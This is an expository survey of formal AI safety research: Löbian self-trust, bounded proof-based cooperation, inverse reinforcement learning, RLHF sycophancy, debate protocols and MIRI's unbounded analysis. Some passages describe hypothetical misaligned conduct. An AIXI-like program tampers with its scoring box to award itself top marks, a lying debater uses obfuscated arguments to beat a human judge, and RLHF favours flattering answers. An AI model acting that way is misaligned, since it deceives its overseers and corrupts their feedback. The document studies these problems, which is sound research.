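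In Dai's original version, the agent chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability p, it expects 10p from green and 5(1 − p) from red, so it presses red whenever p is below one-third. An agent that presses red both times for this reason would gain by rewriting itself. Any proof that the agent won't modify itself has to assume that it faces no such problems.

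The paper's main theorem concerns an agent that could fix one of its later actions in advance. Let b be the action it might force on its later self and u its utility. The argument runs

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{force } b) &= \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{act normally now, do } b \text{ later})\\
&\le \max_{a,\,b'} \mathbb{E}(u \mid a \text{ now, } b' \text{ later})\\
&\le \max_{a} \mathbb{E}(u \mid a \text{ now, follow the usual rule later})\\
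&= \max_{a} \mathbb{E}(u \mid a \text{ now}).
\end{aligned}$$

The first equation is a fairness assumption that forcing b is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then doing b anyway. The next line holds because the best pair of actions is at least as good as any particular pair. The line after that rests on the assumption that the agent expects its usual rule to do at least as well as the best pair, and the last equation holds because the agent knows it will follow that rule. Forcing the later action therefore gains nothing.

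The theorem barely satisfies the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't need to know which action it will take later, but it must estimate the value of that action as accurately as if it already knew it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Each self-modification can change only one later action. The agent's probabilities must also describe themselves, which is hard to arrange without contradiction.

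This model represents an agent's ignorance of its own future choices but not the work of making them, since the agent still finds every maximum exactly. Demski and colleagues want to add limits on computation by using logical induction. Logical induction has its own results about self-trust, but it combines badly with updateless decision theory. Under that theory, the agent should honour commitments it would have made at the start. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has hardly started computing, so the agent would be honouring commitments based on more or less arbitrary beliefs.

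Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changed how the model treats self-modification. According to the *Understanding Trust project update*, the earlier theorems assumed a special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are known and certain. In the later paper, the agent thinks any action might disrupt its own computation. This is closer to the case of a physical robot, which could damage its processor by falling down the stairs.

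According to MATS, Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. He now works on agents that do update on what they learn, because this is somewhat closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. In *What comes with cheap math?*, he says he hopes the work will give some indication of when recursive self-improvement goes well or badly. He does much of the mathematics with Claude 4.8, which he says shifts his attention from the proofs to the intuitions behind them.

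Demski's definition of trust applies to other problems more easily than his theorems do. It covers people's trust in an AI system and a corrigible system's trust in the people who correct it. By this definition, the realistic chess player described by Everitt and colleagues trusts its later self but not its designers. The main theorem, however, requires the agent to know the trusted party's decision rule. That is reasonable for an agent thinking about its own next step, but people and AI systems don't know each other's decision rules in this way. Demski and colleagues admit that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

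### Cooperation with limited proof search

Löb's theorem makes it harder for an agent to trust its successor, but it can help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If they play once and can't inspect each other's reasoning, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

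When players are programs that can read each other's source code, the easiest way to get cooperation is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls this program CliqueBot. It can't be exploited, but it is fragile, because one extra space or renamed variable in the opponent's code makes it defect against a program that behaves identically.

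FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, there is no such proof for a program that always defects, so FairBot defects too. It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes φ true. This reasoning proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable, and both programs cooperate. The programs need □φ → φ for only this one statement, and their own code guarantees it, whereas the agent in the successor case needed it for a whole range of statements. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) worked this out for a whole family of programs that act on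 what they can prove.

The 2014 version ignores the computation needed to find proofs. A real program can't search forever, so a bounded FairBot checks all proofs of up to k symbols and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. Löb's original theorem no longer settles the outcome, because a proof may exist but be longer than k symbols. The argument also moves from "T proves ψ" to "T proves that T proves ψ", and the second proof may be longer than the first.

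Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem that keeps count of these lengths. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate". In its simplest form, the theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \forall k > k_1\,\big(\Box_k\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k)\big), \text{ then } T \vdash \forall k > k_2\;\varphi(k) \text{ for some } k_2.$$

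FairBot's code guarantees the condition, because a copy that finds a short enough proof of cooperation cooperates. So for every k above some threshold, T proves that the two programs cooperate. The programs also have to find the proof within their own limit, which they can do because a single proof of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing in that number, which takes about log k symbols. For large enough k, the fixed length plus a small multiple of log k is less than k, so both programs find the proof.

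Two copies of FairBot with a very low search limit find no proof and defect, so raising both limits can turn mutual defection into cooperation. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots don't need identical code to cooperate. But FairBot isn't the best reply to every opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, it proves that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates and gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting.

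Critch's model limits the length of proofs but not the time it takes to find them. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 symbols, so no computer could search them all. Programmers can avoid the search by supplying the proofs themselves. *Math for AI safety* describes a project that does this automatically for pairs of programs in Lean 4, software that checks mathematical proofs. The model also assumes that each program can read the other's code perfectly and that short proofs about that code exist. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers.

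Critch's bounded theorem is a general mathematical result that applies well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. But limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle for the agent that wants to approve an equally strong successor. If the agent had a single argument, valid for every large k, that any statement with a proof of at most k symbols is true, then by the theorem its system would also prove false statements.

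## Problem-driven models of limited humans and limited judges

The models of self-modification deal with the limits of the AI system, but two other safety problems involve the limits of people. An AI system that learns people's goals by watching them has to allow for their mistakes, and a person who supervises a more capable system can check only a little of its work. Both problems involve bounded rationality, but their models have almost nothing in common.

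### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. The learner looks for a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. If people always chose the best option, every choice would reveal their favourite. Since they don't, researchers usually assume the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often:

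$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably they choose well. A person with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the best option.

Suppose a commuter can take the motorway, which is worth 1, or a back road, which is worth 0. The commuter takes the motorway with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, when β = 1, and 99.3% when β = 5. If the back road were worth 0.9 instead, the commuter with β = 5 would take the motorway only 62% of the time. As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) points out, the model captures how people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

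A learner uses the formula in reverse. If the commuter takes the motorway on 73% of mornings, a learner that assumes β = 1 concludes that the motorway is worth 1 more than the back road, while one that assumes β = 5 concludes that it is worth only 0.2 more. Developers use the same formula to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward for each response so that those choices are likely under the formula.

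The model is a poor account of limited thinking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser must know the exact value of every action. The commuter would have to know exactly how good each road is and then sometimes take the wrong one at random. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a fixed β also treats people's errors as uniform noise, although many are systematic. If the commuter always takes the motorway because they mistakenly believe the back road is busy, more observations only make the learner more confident that the commuter prefers motorways.

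### Goals and errors cannot be separated by observation

A more ambitious approach is to infer people's errors along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner sees the behaviour p(R) and has to recover p and R. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

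Two explanations of the same commuter show the difficulty:

| | Sensible explanation | Reversed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the motorway | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for the back road | 0 | 0 |
| How the commuter chooses | Takes the highest reward | Takes the lowest reward |
| What the commuter does | Takes the motorway | Takes the motorway |

An AI system that accepted the reversed explanation would helpfully send the commuter down the back road. The trick works for any planner, however biased. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

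$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R),$$

so the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour.

Preferring the simpler explanation gives little reason to choose the sensible pair over the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible pair gives a program for the reversed pair, so in any reasonable programming language their lengths are almost equal.

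Other wrong explanations may be simpler than the sensible one. The commuter might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. A short program can construct either explanation from the shortest description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour.

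Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that sensible explanations are considerably longer, because they must also contain facts about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is only a conjecture, but the reversed pair is enough on its own to refute the appeal to simplicity.

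Whatever the AI system does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss. For example, if one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the system can't tell which is which, the best it can do is toss a coin. Compared with always picking the better option, it then loses 1 on average, while picking the worse option would lose 2.

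Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

A general theory of bounded rationality might explain many apparent human biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult to apply, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

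Even a perfect theory of bounded optimality would leave part of the problem unsolved. If the learner assumes that people run the best program their brains can run, it can rule out the reversed explanation, because an equally simple program could take the back road and earn more reward. But the explanation that the commuter wants to do exactly what they do still fits, since their brain can produce that behaviour and no other program would earn a higher reward. The learner therefore also needs an assumption about what people are likely to want.

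### Limits hidden in the list of options

In a December 2018 LessWrong post, *Bounded rationality abounds in models, not explicitly defined*, Armstrong claimed that many models already contain bounded rationality without defining it. For example, an economist might describe a shopper as perfectly rational but let the shopper choose only between two brands of coffee. A real shopper with unlimited time to think could find a cheaper substitute or invent a better coffee machine. The model may predict purchases well, but only because the economist left these options out.

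A learner has to know that the shopper left the coffee machine off the list. If it assumed the shopper was perfectly rational and put the machine back on the list, it would conclude that the shopper doesn't want the money from inventing one. Armstrong's earlier *Model of human (ir)rationality* tries to represent such limits explicitly. It describes a person as a weighted collection of agents, each with its own reward, its own way of updating on evidence and its own bounded rationality, written as a function f. Anyone who uses the model must still specify f for a real person.

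### When the model of human error is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is off by more than a given amount. They found that, in the worst case, very small departures can cause very large errors, though particular departures may do much less harm.

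*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A language model produces four responses, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of rewards can reproduce them.

The developers fit the Boltzmann model anyway. With b's reward set to 0, the best fit gives a about −0.30, c about 0.12 and d about −0.30. Measured in log odds, people prefer the group of a and b to the group of c and d by about 0.3 on average, mainly because they so strongly prefer b to d. But the fitted rewards are slightly higher on average for c and d, so training would push the model towards that group. The reversal depends partly on how one adds up preferences, since c and d win 52% of the comparisons between groups by a plain count.

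People may also still be learning what is good for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose regret, their average shortfall from the best strategy, shrinks to zero over time. That isn't generally enough to recover their preferences. For example, a newcomer to a city who quickly settles on the best route reveals almost nothing about how the other routes compare. If the person's choices instead come to resemble the Boltzmann model, an algorithm inferring their preferences can bound its error by an amount that depends on how often the person visits each situation.

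Researchers have tried two kinds of repair. One, used in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, varies β between comparisons so the system learns less from judgements that are probably biased. But somebody has to decide which judgements those are, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

The other repair is to train people to answer as the model predicts. In the experiments of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), teaching people a particular model of preference moved their stated preferences towards it. Under one such model, people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward each collects, and under another, by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. Training raters makes the chosen model fit their answers better, but this doesn't show that the model describes what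 they wanted before the training.

### Debate between unlimited debaters

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge, and one side's gain is the other's loss. To study how much such a judge could settle, the paper replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

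Their theorem is about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The driver's problem from earlier is in this class because a computer can try every route in turn and remember only the best so far, which takes little memory but an enormous amount of time.

Say that Alice defends the answer "yes" to a question q and Bob defends "no". Alice makes the statements x₀, x₂ and so on, Bob makes the others, and the judge H outputs 1 if Alice wins. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that the correct answer is "yes" exactly when

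$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In other words, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that she wins whatever he says. The tree of possible debates may be exponentially large, but the judge sees only one path through it. With perfect play, the side with the correct answer wins.

For example, there are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and since the true counts are four and two, at least one of hers is wrong. If she claims three from 8 to 15, Bob challenges that half and she has to split it again. Two more challenges might leave her claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Each challenge halves the range, so 100 challenges are enough for all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰.

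Alice and Bob need far more computing power than the judge. To play perfectly, they must know how many primes are in each huge range. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of up to n bits. For n = 200, a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about forty trillion years. Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computation in their model, and they call the results analogies because they don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

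Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in real debates is an empirical question. "AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two agents revealed parts of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see only six pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Debaters with limited computation

An honest debater who can't play perfectly might lose to a liar. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side always has a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even if the liar has unlimited computation. The protocols model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question in one step. The judge consults real people, while the debaters predict what people would say.

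In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation. The number of questions people must answer does not depend on T.

People often disagree, so a more realistic version lets the oracle answer with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and rejects one because she predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

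Small errors in such predictions could accumulate over a long task. The theorem therefore requires that if every answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ, for some number K. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers, so for a task of 10,000 steps there is little saving unless K is well below 100. The number of answers can be large even when it doesn't grow with the task. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers to one disputed question when K = 1.

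Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system for computations that consult an oracle, so some tasks may not need two debaters.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work. The 2018 protocol avoids this by breaking a claim into subclaims and examining only the disputed ones, but it is vulnerable to what Beth Barnes called obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that x isn't prime, so they know that one of her subclaims must be false. But Bob can't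 tell which without factoring x, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob assign a probability to each subclaim instead of finding the flaw. Alice then says whether his estimate for the current claim is too high or too low, and chooses a subclaim to examine next. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If Bob does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

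An AI system must now be able to answer every subclaim in an honest argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose an argument concludes that a drug works because two-thirds of studies found that it does. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of ten subclaims fails has ρ = 10. With three rounds of subclaims, training needs on the order of ρ³ debates before it provides a useful signal, which is 64 for the drug argument and 1,000 for the argument with ten subclaims.

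If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε once training reaches equilibrium, where ε now sets how often the conditions may fail. For ε = 0.01, that probability is above 95%, but with ρ = 4 and three rounds, each condition may fail on only about 4 questions in 100,000.

If the argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but Bob can still beat a false argument on average. He needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims. With ten subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers. In practice, developers would have to hope that training produces such a Bob.

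An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project later, found and fixed the error. The corrected text is from July 2026.

### Whether one theory could serve both problems

A system that learns people's goals needs to know which mistakes they make so that it can discount them. This requires psychology and some assumptions about what people want. The debate theorems require only a limit on how much the judge can compute or how many questions it can ask people. They apply to a panel of raters as well as to a short program, and adding details about human psychology would make them apply to fewer judges. A theory that covered both problems would need a detailed model of people for the first and would have to leave out nearly all of that detail for the second.

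This favours starting from the problem, but it doesn't show that general theories are useless. Irving and colleagues began with a safety problem and took their main tool from complexity theory, which is a general theory of limited computation. They didn't need a general theory of rational agents.

The two problems also overlap when the judge makes systematic mistakes. If raters consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, a debate protocol can at best return the answer those raters would have reached with unlimited time. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem in the later paper. To correct such errors, designers would have to separate the raters' mistakes from their values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't do this.

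A single theory might therefore be most useful for judges with known biases. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, presented at a 2024 workshop on models of human feedback, proposes one candidate, which describes people and AI systems in the same terms. Its agents try to bring what they expect to happen close to what they prefer, and they can differ in how rational they are and how wrong their picture of the world is. Users of the theory would still have to decide which biases a particular person has, and they can't do that from the person's behaviour alone.

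## Solving the problem without resource limits first

Some researchers first work out what program would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited, and only then ask how a real machine could do something similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this unbounded analysis. It is a third position on method because it concerns when to bring in resource limits, and researchers who adopt it can start from either a safety problem or agents in general.

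### Writing a program for an impossible computer

Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so someone who can't say what program they would run on the unlimited computer has no solution for the real one either. Yudkowsky also argues that such a person is confused about the problem itself, so faster hardware and cleverer shortcuts won't help yet.

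Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a chess program should choose the move with the most "ideal goodness" and gives this quantity a mathematical symbol. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and reads the players' moves, using random numbers for goodness, but would get stuck when trying to replace them. Asking how to compute goodness on an unlimited computer would reveal this problem before anyone wrote the rest of the program. Yudkowsky thinks AI safety is in the same state, because nobody can write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer.

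Failing this test shows that something is missing, but the missing piece may not be an idea about computation. The learner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can't infer people's goals no matter how much computing power it has, because it lacks assumptions about what people are likely to want. Passing the test doesn't prove understanding either, because a program can work while remaining opaque, as trained language models do.

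### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Turk, a figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. He argued correctly that there was a person inside, but he also thought he could prove that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent may do anything. In a passage that ExplorePAHistory reproduces, he concluded that the Turk was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else". According to History of Information, he was comparing the Turk with Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, which could only work out short mathematical tables.

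A machine doesn't need the position to dictate a single move, because it can work through all of them. Let V(s) be the value of position s, counting 1 for a win by White, 0 for a draw and −1 for a win by Black. Then

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_m V(s \text{ after } m) & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_m V(s \text{ after } m) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

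where m ranges over the legal moves. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play by searching ahead in this way in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The opponent's freedom, which Poe thought no machine could handle, appears in the formula as a minimum. White doesn't have to predict Black's reply, only to prepare for the worst one.

The number of possible chess games is finite if a game counts as drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but nobody could examine them all. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations. Forty moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰, and a machine that checked a billion of these continuations a second would need more than 10¹⁰³ years.

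In the same paper, Shannon described a method that a real machine could use. The machine looks a few moves ahead and then estimates the position's value, mainly by counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. If it stops just after its queen takes a defended pawn, it counts a gain of 1, although the opponent will take the queen on the next move, for a net loss of 8. Shannon therefore proposed following exchanges to their end and ignoring unpromising moves.

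*History of Chess Engines* (2026) credits Shannon's paper with nearly every major idea in modern engines, but programmers still needed new ones. One was alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. With 30 legal moves per position, a full search three moves deep for each side reaches 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta pruning always gives the same answer as the full search, and may need to examine only about 54,000 of those positions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

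The unlimited solution defined what a shortcut had to preserve, so programmers could prove that alpha-beta pruning was safe to use, but they needed another way to decide how much a bishop is worth. Poe had overlooked this difference between having a method and being able to carry it out. He assumed that a real chess machine would play perfectly, so he took the Turk's occasional mistakes as evidence that it wasn't one.

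### Soares's defence

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, used the chess story to defend the institute's work. He divided open problems in AI into those people could solve with unlimited computing power and those they couldn't solve even then. Most AI researchers work on the first kind, and he wanted MIRI to work on the second. To find such problems, he asked what would remain unsolved if the task were far simpler. He kept the ones that mathematicians could make progress on, that other AI researchers were likely to neglect, and that people couldn't safely leave to a machine.

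Nobody was supposed to run the resulting algorithms. Soares compared them to probability theory, which is useful even though hardly anyone tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. For example, the theory shows that a system that assigns a hypothesis zero probability can never learn that it is true. Designers can check for this flaw in systems that only approximate the theory.

He didn't think testing could replace this kind of understanding. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. One circuit it found used the tracks on the board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

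Soares also pointed to people who laid theoretical foundations well before anyone could use them, including Alan Turing for computation and Andrey Kolmogorov for probability. These are all successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. Soares and Yudkowsky later came to feel their own alignment research had failed, though that could reflect the difficulty of the problem as much as the method.

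MIRI usually started from a particular piece of the alignment problem. In a 2016 email, Yudkowsky described how he expected work on an AI's off switch to progress. Researchers would first recognise that making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch is an open problem, then solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and only much later get the solution to work with real machine learning.

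Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists decision theory and logical uncertainty alongside error tolerance and value specification. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements one hasn't proved or refuted. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares wrote that the team mostly worked by imagining how to design a safe AI for a computer the size of Jupiter and noting where they got stuck, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. This procedure starts from safety but can lead to general problems about reasoning.

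### Making diamonds with unlimited computing power

One of Soares's examples shows how removing the limits can clarify a question. Suppose a Jupiter-sized computer controls factories and laboratories. Nobody knows how to write a program for it whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible.

Programmers know how to use unlimited computing power to maximise a score. They could write a program similar to AIXI, whose hypotheses about the world are programs. If an indestructible box showed it pictures and marked its answers to questions about them, the program would become very good at answering. But if it could open the box, it would probably alter the box to award top marks every time.

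The program receives no score for diamond, so it would have to look inside its hypotheses and count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. But the hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no part labelled "carbon". Even if the programmers found the right part, the AI might later switch from describing the world in terms of atoms to describing it in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its goal would still have to refer to diamond. Because the thought experiment rules out a slow computer as the explanation, it shows that people don't know how to make a goal refer to things in a changing picture of the world.

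Kaj Sotala objected to this version of the question in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI's Approach*. He suspected that it came from thinking about AIXI, which can derive everything from a single atom-level model of the world. A limited system would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra accuracy was worth the time. Its designers would have to ensure that "carbon" in a coarse model matched the right arrangement of particles in a finer one. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this matching problem anyway, because any general AI would need it. If he is right, the thought experiment correctly identified a gap but was misleading about how to fill it.

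### Turning complaints into requirements

Yudkowsky accepts that an unrealistic assumption can remove the difficulty researchers wanted to understand. His safeguard is to state exactly what is wrong with an unsatisfying solution and require the next one to fix it.

For example, an agent with unlimited computing power could check a successor by simulating everything it would ever do. This makes safe self-modification trivial, but the agent has to be larger than whatever it simulates, so each successor would be weaker than its maker. This limitation motivates the Vingean principle and the requirement that successors can be as capable as their makers. The new problem isn't trivial, because agents that rely on proofs run into the Löbian obstacle. Anyone who thinks the obstacle is only a side effect of using logic now has to show how probabilistic reasoning avoids it.

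A difficulty can also end up in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. For example, the designers of a robot that might drop an anvil on its own head could add to its formula a term for the expected utility of everything that could happen to its hardware. If they can't say how to compute that term, they haven't solved the problem even for a robot with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky suggests being suspicious when a paper on a confusing problem was very easy to write.

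The safeguard depends on somebody noticing the complaint. Yudkowsky concedes that some mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed because nobody can run these programs and watch them fail.

### Sennesh's objection

Jacob Cannell began the exchange about resource limits in the comments on Soares's post. He thought that assuming unlimited computing power might make the right algorithm harder to find, because an unlimited agent would extrapolate far into an exponentially branching future, and defining a utility function over all those branches would be almost impossible. Cannell preferred to test a population of a hundred childlike AIs and keep selecting the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent.

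Eli Sennesh replied to Cannell that such tests require a way to state safety properties that remain strong when the system gets more resources, and Soares endorsed this answer. LessWrong now shows Sennesh's comments as anonymous, but Soares and Cannell name him in their replies.

Sennesh then used the same point against Soares. He argued that if safety depends on an agent's resources, theorems about safety should refer to those resources. He imagined a proof that an agent with a given design becomes less certain about its values as its computing power grows, and acts more cautiously until it gets more training. The proof would include an exact bound on how quickly this happens.

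He had in mind the kind of bound found in learning theory. Suppose a learner chooses among |H| hypotheses, one of which is correct, by picking any that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases if the number of examples m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, about 7,300 examples are enough if the hypotheses are all programs of up to 100 bits. If a faster computer lets the agent consider programs of up to 1,000 bits, it needs about 70,000. An agent that learned people's preferences from 7,300 examples would lose its guarantee when it got the faster computer. Another commenter warned that such bounds cover only learning from labelled examples, and that extending them to a general AI is an open research problem.

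Soares had told Cannell that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because an agent can always leave some of it unused. That is true of the best program available, since a larger computer can run any program that a smaller one can. But Sennesh was talking about a particular design that enlarges its models whenever it can, and such a design may become less safe with more computing power. Soares didn't reply to Sennesh's point in the thread.

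Sennesh also argued that unlimited computation creates paradoxes that finite agents don't face. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Bob wins if the sides match, and Alice wins if they differ. If both could predict each other perfectly, Alice would always show the opposite side from Bob and Bob would always show the same side as Alice, which is impossible. With finite computers, at least one of them runs out of time and has to guess. Sennesh wanted researchers to start with finite resources and treat the infinite case as a limit.

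In 2016, Soares pointed to work by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano that weakens this argument. They had described reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probabilities are exactly balanced, so Alice and Bob can each toss a fair coin and correctly predict that the other will do the same. The contradiction came from assuming perfect prediction of a definite choice, and it can be removed without limiting computing power. Finite limits also don't remove every difficulty with self-reference, since Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

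Soares answered Cannell's claim that intelligence is mostly a mass of approximations too complex to analyse. He said that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their ad hoc rules, before Judea Pearl and others found a unified way to reason with probabilities. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, and that neural networks were now replacing them in most of the others. Soares asked whether Cannell expected a future programmer to say that an AI's model of the world was just a big neural network they had trained for a long time, which is close to what the developers of today's language models would have to say.

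### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

An anonymous reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder considering a grant to MIRI, found a case where ignoring resource limits hid a danger. MIRI's paper "Inductive Coherence" described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, with a guarantee about how those probabilities behave as computation continues forever. The reviewer pointed out that a system could satisfy the guarantee and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation.

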